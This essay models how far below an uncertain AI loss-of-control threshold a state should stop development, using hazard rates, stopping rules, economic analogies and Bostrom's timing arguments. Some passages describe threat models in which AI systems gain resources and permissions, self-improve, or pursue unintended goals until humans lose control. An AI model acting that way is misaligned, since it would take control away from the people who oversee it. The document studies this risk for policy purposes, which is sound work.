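# Safety buffers and stopping rules below an uncertain AI danger threshold

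## Stopping below a danger point whose location is uncertain

The danger threshold of artificial intelligence (AI) is the level of capability beyond which people can no longer control or correct the AI systems they have built. People dispute whether such a threshold exists, and even those who believe it does cannot say where it lies. Each step in capability brings gains, from new medicines to military strength, but one of those steps may permanently end human control. If a government knew where the threshold was, it could stop just below it and keep nearly all the gains. Without that knowledge, a government that takes the threshold seriously has to decide how much possibly safe progress to give up to lower the chance of disaster.

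Capability level here means how far AI development has gone, measured on a single scale. The safety buffer is the distance between the level at which the state stops and the state's initial best estimate of the danger threshold (the mean of its beliefs about where the threshold lies). A stopping rule specifies in advance the level or evidence at which development stops. The rule has to be set early because the pressure to take one more step is likely to be greatest when that step is within reach.

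In late 2026 developers and governments are debating limits on AI development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described halting progress as "infeasible and undesirable" but wanted the industry to slow down. A week earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had proposed a shared measure of progress as a basis for "common limits" on development. The proposal leaves open what milestone would lift a limit and who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Fear of catastrophe had also put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting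 of the American and Chinese presidents, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Yet the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, sets no limit on speed, as the economist Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says there are countless proposals for slowing down but no agreed form for any of them. It nonetheless concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. Setting any such limit requires a view about how far below the danger point a country ought to stay.

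### The threshold as a probability distribution

A state that does not know where the threshold lies can still assign probabilities to its possible locations. F(x) is the probability the state gives to the threshold lying at or below level x. It starts near 0, rises with x, and reaches 1 only if the state is sure that a threshold exists somewhere on the scale. The slope of F, written f(x), is the probability density. The chance that the threshold lies in a short stretch just above x is roughly f(x) times the length of the stretch.

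F(x) measures the risk of the whole climb from the bottom of the scale to x. A state that already stands at x needs a different number. It has come this far without crossing, so it can rule out every location below, and only the remaining probability, 1 − F(x), is still in play. The chance that the next short step crosses the threshold, per unit of capability and given that no earlier step did, is the hazard rate:

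f(x) / (1 − F(x))

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 on a capability scale, then F(x) = x/10 and f(x) = 1/10 throughout that range. The probability that the threshold lies above x is (10 − x)/10, and dividing f(x) by this probability gives a hazard rate of 1/(10 − x).

| Capability level | Chance that the threshold lies at or below it | Hazard rate per unit | Safety buffer if the state stops here |
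|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 5 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.14 | 2 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.50 | −3 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.00 | −4 |

The hazard rate rises even though every location is equally likely. The chance that the threshold lies in the next unit of capability is one in ten at the start and one in two at level 8, where only two units remain. The hazard rate is a rate rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1. At level 9.5 it is 2, and a step of 0.1 from there has a 0.2 chance of crossing the threshold.

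The last column may be misleading. The mean of the threshold is 5, so a state that stops at 3 has a buffer of 2, a fifth of the whole scale, but it has still run a 30 percent chance of losing control on the way up. To reduce that chance to 10 percent, it would have to stop at 1. To reduce it to 1 percent, it would have to stop at 0.1, which allows almost no development. How much safety a buffer of a given size provides depends on how widely the state's uncertainty about the threshold is spread.

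If H is the total hazard over the whole climb (the integral of the hazard rate), the probability of having crossed the threshold is 1 − e^(−H). In the example, H for the climb from 0 to 7.5 is ln 4, about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 percent and agrees with F(7.5). The same formula works when the hazard rate is per unit of time instead of capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines the hazard rate as the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In the paper's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent.

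The flat distribution is a convenience, and other distributions give quite different hazard rates at high levels. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rivals developing a dangerous technology and allow for a constant hazard rate, which corresponds to an exponentially distributed threshold. If that threshold has a mean of 5, the hazard rate is 0.2 at every level, so a state at level 8 faces the same danger as it did at the start. Under the flat distribution, it would face five times the danger it did at the start. Doubt about whether a threshold exists also lowers the hazard rate. If a state assigns a one-in-five chance to there being no threshold and spreads the remaining probability evenly from 0 to 10, its hazard rate at level 8 is 0.22 instead of 0.5. Choosing among these distributions is a matter of judgment because there are no past crossings to learn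 from. To decide where to stop, a state must also weigh the hazard rate against what it would gain from the next step.

### Risk from advancing and risk from staying

The risk in the example does not depend on time. A state that climbs to level 3 has a 30 percent chance of crossing the threshold, whether the climb takes one year or ten. If it arrives safely and stops, it runs no further risk, however long it keeps using the systems it has. This is because the example treats the threshold as a fixed point. The probabilities describe the state's uncertainty about where that point is, and a state that stays at the same level cannot cross it.

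Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that the hazard comes from developing the technology and never from using it, so stopping ends the danger while the developers keep the profits from what they have already built. In their starkest example, AI becomes able to improve itself rapidly once it passes some unknown level, and the resulting loss of control leads to extinction.

Other dangers accumulate over time. Each further month of use gives a deployed model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. In *Risk Ceilings*, Gan calls this "state hazard" ("state" meaning a condition) and contrasts it with "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, a distinction he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Plainer names for the two are risk from staying and risk from advancing, respectively.

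Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a situation in which AI remains dangerous even if it stops advancing. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. The trigger might be misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger, because malfunctions would still occur occasionally. They recommend using monitoring, limits on what systems may do, and emergency plans indefinitely to keep this state from leading to a loss of control, since a one-time decision to stop advancing would not be enough.

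One formula in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* holds both risks. With x for the capability level and v for the speed of advance in units per month, Gan's hazard per month comes to

[s(x) + g(x) · v] · e^(−S)

where s(x) is the risk from staying at level x for a month, g(x) is the risk from advancing by one unit, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down both. Suppose first that s(x) and S are zero. Doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard and halves the number of months, so the total for the climb does not change. That is the unknown fixed threshold, with g(x) as the hazard rate f(x)/(1 − F(x)). Now suppose that the state pauses, so that v is zero. The risk from advancing disappears and s(x) · e^(−S) remains.

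If a state stays at level 3 with a 1 percent monthly risk from staying and makes no progress in safety, the chance of catastrophe is 11 percent in the first year, passes 50 percent in just under six years, and eventually approaches certainty. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the pace he assumes for a lab going at full speed multiplies the hazard by about 0.36. If the monthly risk shrank at that pace, even an endless pause would add only about 11 percent in total. Gan presents his calibration as an illustrative scenario, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

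A rule against the risk from advancing can simply set a maximum capability level. A rule against the risk from staying must also say how long development may remain at a level and what happens if safety work does not improve, such as which systems are withdrawn or which permissions they lose. A rule that reduces one risk can increase the other. Gan works out a special case in which all the risk comes from staying and safety knowledge grows only with time. In that case, slower development raises the total hazard because it lengthens exposure. This result depends on his assumption that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists in every domain, perhaps because such a system, if still under control, can help align its successors. Anyone who doubts this assumption has little reason to favor faster development through the dangerous period.

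No one knows how real AI danger divides between the two. Gan's baseline assumes an equal split. The fixed threshold fits sudden self-improvement fairly well, but it is a poor fit for a world where widely deployed systems could malfunction at any time.

### Assumptions behind the single threshold

The example puts all of AI development on one scale, which is a strong simplification. Gan does the same with an index that runs from 0, for an AI that automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The closest thing to a practical scale is perhaps Pachocki's proposal of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities in a particular window of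 perplexity and admitting that he does not know what they will be. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models cut text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Pachocki has reservations too, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Letting a model reason in writing before it answers drastically raises its capabilities without changing its perplexity. Perplexity also has an unknown floor, near which small improvements correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

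The size of a buffer depends on how the capability scale is stretched. Relabeling every level x in the example as x²/10 turns level 5 into 2.5 and moves the mean of the threshold from 5 to about 3.3. A state that stops at the old level 5 has no buffer on the old scale but a buffer of about 0.8 on the new one, even though it stops at the same point in AI development. Its chance of having crossed the threshold is 50 percent on both scales. When two governments measure capability differently, it is therefore safer to compare their probabilities of crossing than the sizes of their buffers.

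A single threshold is also a simplification. Stix and colleagues sort loss of control into three degrees by how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt: "deviation", which is relatively easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people can still contain with difficulty; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and at its worst means human extinction. A country might pass into the milder degrees well before the permanent one. In Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell also doubts that the transition is sharp. He describes an earlier transition that is much harder to perceive, when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. That point depends on how fast both capability research and control research are progressing,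 so no capability scale can show it. A state could pass it while a capability buffer still kept it far below the danger threshold.

Definitions also differ on whether control, once lost, can be regained. Stix and colleagues find that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, both describe a situation with no clear path back. The example assumes that control cannot be regained. If people could recover from crossing the danger point, they would suffer some harm but learn from it, and a smaller buffer would be enough.

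Two further assumptions are easier to overlook. The first is that a state would know immediately if it had crossed the threshold. The hazard rate is conditional on not having crossed so far, so it is useful only to a state that can tell whether it has crossed. If a state could lose control without noticing, a year without incident at level 8 would be poor evidence that level 8 was safe. The second assumption is that the threshold is fixed. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers the hazard at every later level. The practical advice of Stix and colleagues takes a system's capabilities as given and concerns where people deploy it and what they permit it to do. On either view, the same level can be dangerous in one year and tolerable in another, depending on the precautions.

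## Where a state with no rival should stop

A state with no rival can set its own pace, so before each step it only has to compare what the step would add with what it might destroy. Suppose the state has safely reached capability level x and gets a benefit B(x) from the AI it has built. Crossing the threshold would end that benefit and cause a further loss L, which covers everything people would lose besides the gains from AI. In the example, B(x) = x, so each unit of capability adds one unit of benefit, and L is measured in the same units.

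If L = 4 and each step is one unit, a state at level 2 should move to level 3 and stop there. At level 2, the threshold may lie anywhere from 2 to 10, so the next step has a seven-in-eight chance of being safe. A safe step adds 1, so the expected gain is 0.875. There is also a one-in-eight chance that the state loses the 2 it already has and 4 more, an expected loss of 0.75, which is smaller than the gain. At level 3, the next step has a six-in-seven chance of being safe, so the expected gain is about 0.86, but the expected loss is one-seventh of 7, which is 1.

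As the steps get shorter, the chance of surviving each one approaches 1 and the comparison becomes

B′(x) > h(x) · [B(x) + L]

where B′(x) is the extra benefit per unit of capability and h(x) is the hazard rate. The state goes on while the left side is larger and stops when the two sides are equal. In the example the left side is always 1. With L = 4, the right side grows as follows.

| Capability level | Hazard rate per unit | Benefit so far plus L | Expected loss per unit of advance |
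|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 8 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 9 | 1.80 |

The expected loss rises for two reasons. The hazard rate goes up, and the state has more to lose the further it has come.

The state gets the same answer if it chooses its level once, before the climb begins. A plan to stop at x succeeds with probability 1 − x/10 and fails with probability x/10, so its expected payoff is

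(1 − x/10) · x − (x/10) · L

The slope of this expression is 1 − x/5 − L/10, which is zero at x = 5 − L/2. If L is 0, the state stops at 5, the mean of the threshold, with no buffer and a 50 percent chance of having crossed it. If L is 4, the state stops at 3, with a buffer of 2 and a 30 percent chance of having crossed. If L is 10, it never starts. A wider distribution would change these numbers but not the rule.

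The expected payoff is fairly flat near its peak. With L = 4, it is 0.9 for stopping at 3 and 0.8 for stopping at either 2 or 4, but the risk of disaster is 20 percent at 2 and 40 percent at 4. A state that doubts its own estimates can therefore stop a little early and lose little expected payoff.

### The payoff's growth rate against the hazard rate

When a disaster costs the state its whole payoff and nothing more, L is zero. Dividing both sides of the condition by B(x) then leaves

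B′(x) / B(x) > h(x)

The left side is the growth rate of the payoff, the proportion by which one more unit of capability would raise it. Fudenberg and Koh give the rule in this form because in their model a disaster permanently reduces every developer's payoff to zero. A developer with no active rival continues until the growth rate of its payoff falls to the hazard rate. In the example, the payoff grows at a rate of 1/x and the hazard rate is 1/(10 − x), so the two are equal at level 5. With a positive L, the developer instead compares the hazard rate with the growth rate of everything at stake, 1/(x + L). If L = 4, it stops at level 3, where both rates are one-seventh.

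A large payoff is therefore not in itself a reason to continue. If L is zero and AI turns out to be worth twice as much at every level, the gain from the next step and the loss if it goes wrong both double, so the stopping level stays the same.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with competition between firms removed, the payoff grows at a constant rate of 0.3 per unit of capability. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The developer should stop where the two rates meet, at a capability level of about 1.01, by which point it has run a 22 percent risk of disaster. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.2, the two would never meet, so the developer would never stop and disaster would be certain to happen eventually. Few people would accept advice never to stop, and it depends on a payoff that grows exponentially without limit. If the benefits of AI eventually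 level off, the developer should stop at some level even under a constant hazard rate.

Looking one step ahead finds the best level only if the growth rate falls below the hazard rate once and stays there, which Fudenberg and Koh assume. Suppose that a breakthrough at level 4 brought 5 extra units of benefit. With L = 4, a small step from level 3 would still not look worth the risk. But a plan to climb to level 4 would have an expected payoff of 3.8 from the start, compared with 0.9 for stopping at level 3. People who want to continue because they expect a large benefit just ahead are making this kind of argument. It can be right, but it needs evidence about the level at which the benefit would come, because a government that accepted the argument at every level would never stop.

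Fudenberg and Koh's developers discount the future, valuing a payoff less the later it comes, but the discount rate does not appear in the stopping condition. Suppose that AI brings a state 100 a year, and that one more step would add 2 a year permanently but carry a 1 percent chance of ending the whole stream. At a discount rate of 5 percent, 100 a year forever is worth 2,000 today, so the expected loss is 20 and the gain is about 40. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the stream is worth 10,000, so the expected loss is 100 and the gain is about 200. The gain is about twice the loss at either rate because both are permanent changes that begin at the same moment, so discounting shrinks them by the same factor.

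If the gain is permanent, an impatient government thus has no better case for going further than a patient one. If part of the gain is temporary, such as a military lead that lasts a few years, the discount rate matters. An impatient government gives the temporary gain more weight relative to the permanent loss, so it stops later.

### Why a safe climb does not raise the stopping level

Suppose that the state with L = 4 has reached level 2 and nothing has gone wrong. It now knows that the threshold lies above 2, and its best estimate of the threshold has risen from 5 to 6. Some officials will want to raise the stopping level as well. To check whether they are right, the state can redo the calculation with what it now knows. The chance of crossing on the way from 2 to x is (x − 2)/8, so the expected payoff from a plan to stop at x is

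[(10 − x) · x − (x − 2) · 4] / 8

This is 2 if the state stays at level 2, 2.125 if it stops at 3, and 2 if it stops at 4, so the best level is still 3.

Safe arrival at level 2 does not change the stopping level, because the hazard rate was conditional on survival from the beginning. When the state planned its climb, it judged the step from 3 on the assumption that every earlier step had gone well, since otherwise it would never face that step. Having climbed safely so far is therefore no reason to go further. The state could have other reasons to revise its plan, such as larger benefits than it expected or a measurement that indicates how near the threshold is.

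A state that keeps a fixed distance below its latest best estimate of the danger threshold will go too far. At the start the estimate is 5, so a buffer of 2 gives a stopping level of 3. By the time the state reaches 3, the estimate has risen to 6.5, which seems to permit 4.5. At 4.5 the estimate is 7.25, which seems to permit 5.25. The state stops only at level 6, where the estimate is 8. By then it has run a 60 percent risk of disaster, twice what it had planned. With L = 4, the expected payoff of a plan to stop at 6 is zero, so the state could have done as well by never developing AI. Each revision looks prudent because it preserves the full buffer. The state can avoid this mistake only by measuring the buffer from its initial estimate.

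Survival does matter for a state that is already above its stopping level, perhaps because it adopted a rule late. If the state with L = 4 is safely at level 4, it should stay there. Going back to 3 would give up one unit of benefit without reducing risk, because the threshold is fixed and the state has not crossed it at 4. Advancing would bring a gain of 1 per unit, but the expected loss per unit at level 4 is 1.33.

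### Unknown deposits, nuclear waste and groundwater

Economists had worked on this problem for decades before anyone applied it to AI. Kemp and Long (2007), in *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size*, trace it to Murray Kemp's 1976 essay "How to eat a cake of unknown size", about how best to use up a deposit of unknown size. The amount extracted so far corresponds to the capability level, and the size of the deposit corresponds to the threshold. The large difference is that the owner of a deposit benefits only from what is extracted, so the owner gains nothing by stopping for good and has to decide how fast to extract. A state can gain from stopping because it can go on using the AI it has already built.

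Another early paper, Cropper's *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976), covers both a deposit of unknown size and a pollution problem. For the deposit, Cropper multiplies the benefit from consumption by the probability that the deposit has not yet run out, which plays the same role as the factor 1 − x/10 in the example. She finds that a society that does not know its reserves may do best to use them up faster than one that does, so uncertainty does not always call for restraint.

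Cropper's pollution problem concerns nuclear energy, whose waste is fairly harmless until it reaches a critical level. In her model, chance sets a new critical level at every moment, independently of the past. She calls this objective uncertainty and distinguishes it from the decision maker's ignorance. A lethal dose of radiation, for example, differs from one person to the next. A society that has lived safely with a given amount of waste for years faces the same danger from it tomorrow, and it can lower that danger by reducing the amount. She finds that such a society may have two resting points, one with little pollution and consumption and another with more of both, and that the choice between them depends heavily on where it starts.

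In *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, Tsur and Zemel (1994) replace the moving threshold with one that is fixed but unknown. They study an underground reservoir that rain refills and that salt water will ruin if the water level falls below the threshold. The disaster can happen only when the water drops below its lowest level so far. If users extract exactly as much as the rain restores, the level stays constant and the risk is zero.

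If the users knew the critical level, they would move toward a single best water level from any starting point. Because they don't know it, there is a range of levels at which the best choice is to stay put. Tsur and Zemel explain the range by an expected loss, which they calculate as the hazard rate times the permanent stream of benefits that a disaster would end. Within the range, this loss outweighs the gain from drawing the water down further. Users who start above the range draw the water down to its edge and stop. In one worked example, the range covers over 40 percent of the levels at which users who knew the threshold would have kept drawing the water down. The AI example has the same structure. With L = 4, a state below level 3 climbs to 3, and a state already safely above 3 stays where it is.

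Tsur and Zemel also note that when a stock can only shrink, information that users gain along the way cannot affect any decision they make before the disaster. For the same reason, a safe climb does not change the stopping level. They also prove that, even when rain can refill the reservoir, at least one best plan never reverses direction, so users gain nothing by drawing the water down to test a level and then retreating. The discount rate remains in their condition, however, because part of the gain from lowering the water is a one-time quantity of extra water.

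Staying put is safe only if the state controls its own capability level. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) models a resource whose reserves fluctuate at random, for instance with the weather. The manager runs no risk while reserves are above their historic minimum, but a random drop can take them to a new minimum even if nobody extracts anything. AI capability might also drift. If users keep finding better ways to apply existing models, a state's capability could still rise after it stops training new ones, so it would have to stop training somewhat below its intended level.

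### When the threshold becomes a hazard over time

Many models of environmental disasters give the disaster a probability per year rather than a level at which it happens. In *Threatening thresholds?*, Diekert (2017) objects that in most of these models the disaster is certain to happen eventually, even if people stop extracting or polluting altogether. He considers it more realistic that people can avoid the disaster by staying at or below a level that has not caused it so far.

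A fixed yearly hazard is a constant risk from staying, so the total chance of disaster approaches certainty unless something, such as safety research, shrinks the hazard fast enough. An analyst can easily introduce such a hazard by mistake. A state that climbs through level 3 at one unit a year faces a hazard of about 0.14 a year, which disappears when the state stops. An analyst who took 0.14 as a fixed yearly hazard at level 3 would conclude that a state that had stopped there still faced a 76 percent chance of disaster within ten years, when the correct figure under a fixed threshold is zero. Tsur and Zemel's formula, like Gan's, avoids this mistake because it multiplies the hazard per unit of water level by the speed at which the water is falling.

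In their survey *The Economics of Tipping Points*, Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024) distinguish a threshold that is fixed but unknown from one that varies at random, in which case no level is ever completely safe. They show that a hazard over time works like an addition to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 3 percent and a yearly hazard of 2 percent, a state should discount the future at 5 percent, which lowers the value of a permanent benefit of 100 a year from about 3,300 to 2,000.

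The right choice for a state then depends on whether its own actions affect the hazard. Li and colleagues give the example of an asteroid that nobody can deflect, which would tend to make people consume more before it arrives. A government that saw AI disaster as equally beyond its control would have a reason to take the benefits early, and a limit on capability would only cost it money. According to the survey, this conclusion depends on assumptions about people's preferences.

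If the hazard rises with the capability level, retreating to a lower level may be worthwhile, which it never is under a fixed threshold. Suppose a state earns 3 a year at level 3, with a yearly hazard of 3 percent, and could earn 2 a year at level 2, with a hazard of 0.5 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, staying is worth 3/0.06, or 50, and retreating is worth 2/0.035, or about 57. At a discount rate of 10 percent, staying is worth about 23 and retreating about 19. The choice therefore depends on the state's patience, which is irrelevant under a fixed threshold.

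The type of danger also affects what a government can learn from years without disaster. Li and colleagues compare two climate models that make opposite assumptions. In the first, by Lemoine and Traeger, the dangerous temperature is fixed and equally likely to lie anywhere up to a known maximum, as in the AI example. The risk of each further degree rises as the world warms, and the best carbon tax grows faster than the economy. In the second, by Gerlagh and Liski, nobody knows whether there is a yearly hazard at all. Each year without disaster makes the hazard less likely to exist, so the best carbon tax can grow more slowly than the economy. If a government began with even odds between no hazard and a hazard of 10 percent a year, ten years without disaster would lower the chance that the hazard exists from 50 percent to about 26 percent. For AI, a decade without disaster at level 3 could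 likewise be good evidence that staying at level 3 is safe, but it would not be evidence about a fixed threshold above level 3.

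## How stakes and wider uncertainty change the buffer

The running example can test the common view that the less a government knows about where a danger lies, the further away it should stay. The best estimate of the threshold remains 5 and L remains 4, but the threshold is now equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 − w and 5 + w. Setting w to 5 gives the same range as before, 0 to 10, while setting it to 1 narrows the range to 4 to 6.

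| w | Range of the threshold | Best stopping level | Safety buffer | Risk of crossing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3 to 7 | 3 | 2 | 0% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2 to 8 | 2 | 3 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 19% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 3 | 2 | 30% | 0.9 |

The common view holds until w reaches 3. Up to that point, the state stops at the bottom of the range and takes no risk. Beyond it, the buffer shrinks as the uncertainty grows, and the state starts to accept a chance of disaster.

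The reason is that avoiding all risk means giving up too much benefit as the range widens. With w = 1, the first step beyond level 4 has a hazard rate of 0.5 and puts 8 units at stake (4 of benefit and 4 of L), so the expected loss is 4 per unit against a gain of 1. With w = 4, the range begins at level 1, where only 5 units are at stake and the hazard rate is only 0.125 because the same probability is spread over a wider range. The expected loss is about 0.6 per unit, which is less than the gain of 1, so the step is worth taking. A state that insisted on zero risk would get a payoff of 1 instead of 1.3, and with w = 5 it would have to do without AI altogether.

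The state's expected payoff falls with every increase in w, even where a larger w leads it to choose a smaller buffer. The state would therefore gain from better knowledge of the threshold in those cases too.

The turning point depends on the stakes. The buffer grows until w = (5 + L)/3, which is about 1.7 if L is 0, 3 if L is 4, and 5 if L is 10. For someone who thinks L is at least 10, more uncertainty therefore calls for a larger buffer throughout this example.

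The side on which the new uncertainty falls also matters. If the threshold could lie anywhere from 0 to 14, its mean would be 7 and the state would stop at 5, two levels later than before, with the same buffer of 2. Lemoine and Traeger (2012) find a similar effect in a climate model in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*. They keep the lowest possible threshold temperature fixed and raise the highest from 3°C to 9°C. As the range widens, the best carbon tax falls toward the level it would have without a threshold.

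### Precaution that rises and then falls

Environmental economists Brozović and Schlenker (2011) describe this pattern in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, concluding that reducing uncertainty can first increase and then decrease the best amount of precaution. They use this to explain why some regulators want to cut pollution immediately until the science is clearer, while others want to wait for clearer science before making costly cuts. Both sides may share the same goals and ecosystem model but start from different degrees of uncertainty.

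Brozović and Schlenker (2007) explain the mechanism in an earlier conference paper, *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*. A manager decides how much pollution to allow into, say, a lake. Once pollution passes some threshold, the lake adds more of its own. If the manager is almost sure that the threshold is far away, a cut hardly changes the chance of crossing it. If the threshold could be almost anywhere, a cut of practical size also does little, because it covers only a small part of the range. Cuts are most worthwhile when uncertainty is between these extremes.

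The lake in their example can recover, and they suppose that an irreversible threshold would give the manager a stronger reason to stay away from it. In the AI example, the loss is permanent and the buffer still rises and then falls, so the pattern does not depend on recovery being possible.

The same paper reports an opposite result by Tsur and Zemel, who find that uncertainty about a threshold's location always makes the manager more careful when the damage is reversible. The disagreement is partly over what "more uncertainty" means. In Tsur and Zemel's line of work, it means a higher hazard rate, and a higher hazard rate at every level never gives a state reason to go further. Widening the range, however, can raise or lower the hazard rate. Just above level 3, the rate is zero with w = 1, 0.25 with w = 2, and 0.14 with w = 5. A government that learns that its estimate of the threshold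 is less reliable than it thought should therefore ask how this changes the hazard rate of its next few steps.

*Optimal management with potential regime shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2011) compares how best to manage a resource with and without a possible threshold. They say that earlier models in which a resource collapses give ambiguous answers about precaution. In their own model, if crossing the threshold changes how the resource behaves and the manager can affect the odds of crossing, the threat always leads to more precaution.

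### When the probabilities themselves are unknown

So far the state has trusted a single distribution. In practice its experts may disagree about the distribution. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty.

Suppose one expert thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and another thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 6. With L = 4, the first would stop at 3 and the second at 1. A state that gives them equal weight should stop at 1.75. Under a worst-case rule, the state would instead choose the stopping level at which the lower of the two experts' expected payoffs is highest. The second expert's expected payoff is always the lower one, so the state would stop at 1.

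If a third expert puts the threshold between 0 and 4, the best level on that view is 0, so under the worst-case rule the state never starts, however little it trusts this expert. If it instead gave the third expert a weight of 1 percent and the first 99 percent, it would stop at 2.9. The main objection to worst-case rules is that they can forbid every step, because someone can always suggest that the threshold lies just ahead. A defender could admit only distributions supported by some evidence, but then the decision depends on which experts are included, and the rule provides no way to choose them. The rule is also hard to apply if stopping has a worst case of its own, such as a pandemic that better AI would have prevented.

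The precautionary principle is milder. As worded in *what don’t we know about climate change?*, it says that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This still lets governments weigh costs and does not settle how large a buffer should be, so a government could cite the principle for stopping at 3 or at 1.

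An ambiguity-averse rule lies between averaging over outcomes and planning for the worst case. Lemoine and Traeger's decision maker still uses probabilities but gives the bad outcome extra weight when the probabilities are poorly known. One effect on policy concerns how much the decision maker will pay to make crossing the threshold less likely, and the other concerns how much harm an extra tonne of carbon does before and after the crossing. These effects can oppose each other, so ambiguity aversion does not necessarily lead to more caution.

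In their climate simulations, ambiguity aversion has a small effect. The possibility of a tipping point raises the near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent in their main cases, but going from no ambiguity aversion to an extreme degree of it adds 6 percent to the tax in 2015 and 7 to 12 percent in 2050, for tipping points of medium strength. Their later article, *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), also finds that ambiguity aversion raises the tax "only by a small amount".

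That small number arguably should not be carried over to AI. In their formula, when the yearly hazard is small, the extra weight on avoiding a crossing grows with the size of the loss, and human extinction is a far larger loss than a faster-warming climate. They also find that at high hazards an ambiguity-averse planner may prefer to save resources for life after the crossing, but that motive disappears if the crossing causes extinction.

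Other climate work estimates a larger effect from uncertainty. Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, estimates that not knowing the probabilities raises the social cost of carbon by 12 to 50 percent compared with full information, and that discovering a tipping point early would reduce this premium by only 9 percent. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, look for policies that work well under a broad notion of uncertainty and study when greater concern about that uncertainty matters.

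### Bostrom's case for accepting high risks

Disagreement about the stakes can move the stopping level much further than ambiguity does. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could cure disease and reverse aging. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

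His first model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone's death rate would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when

(1 − p) · 1,400 > 40

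which is true for any p below about 97 percent.

That cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect 60 years instead, it would be 33 percent. The calculation also assumes that a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, which Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the same comparison gives a cut-off of about 44 percent.

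In the running example, his view amounts to a small L. Suppose AI at level 10 would add 1,360 years to the average life, and the gain grows in proportion to capability. Each unit of capability then adds 136 years. If AI crosses the threshold, people lose the 40 years they would have had anyway, so L is 40/136, or about 0.3. If the gain in life expectancy were smaller, L would be larger.

| Years of life that AI at level 10 would add | L | Best stopping level | Risk of crossing |
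|---|---|---|---|
| 1,360 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 49% |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 30% |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The last row may look odd, since a 33 percent risk is acceptable in Bostrom's first model in exchange for 20 extra years. But in that model a single gamble brings the whole gain, while in the example the gain comes in pieces, and the first unit adds 2 years of life with an expected loss of 4 years.

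Bostrom's second model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting costs lives, because about 2.5 percent of people die of ordinary causes. The best moment to launch comes when another year of safety work would save no more expected life than those deaths take away. If the risk starts at 50 percent, his formula gives these delays:

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Best delay | Risk at launch |
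|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

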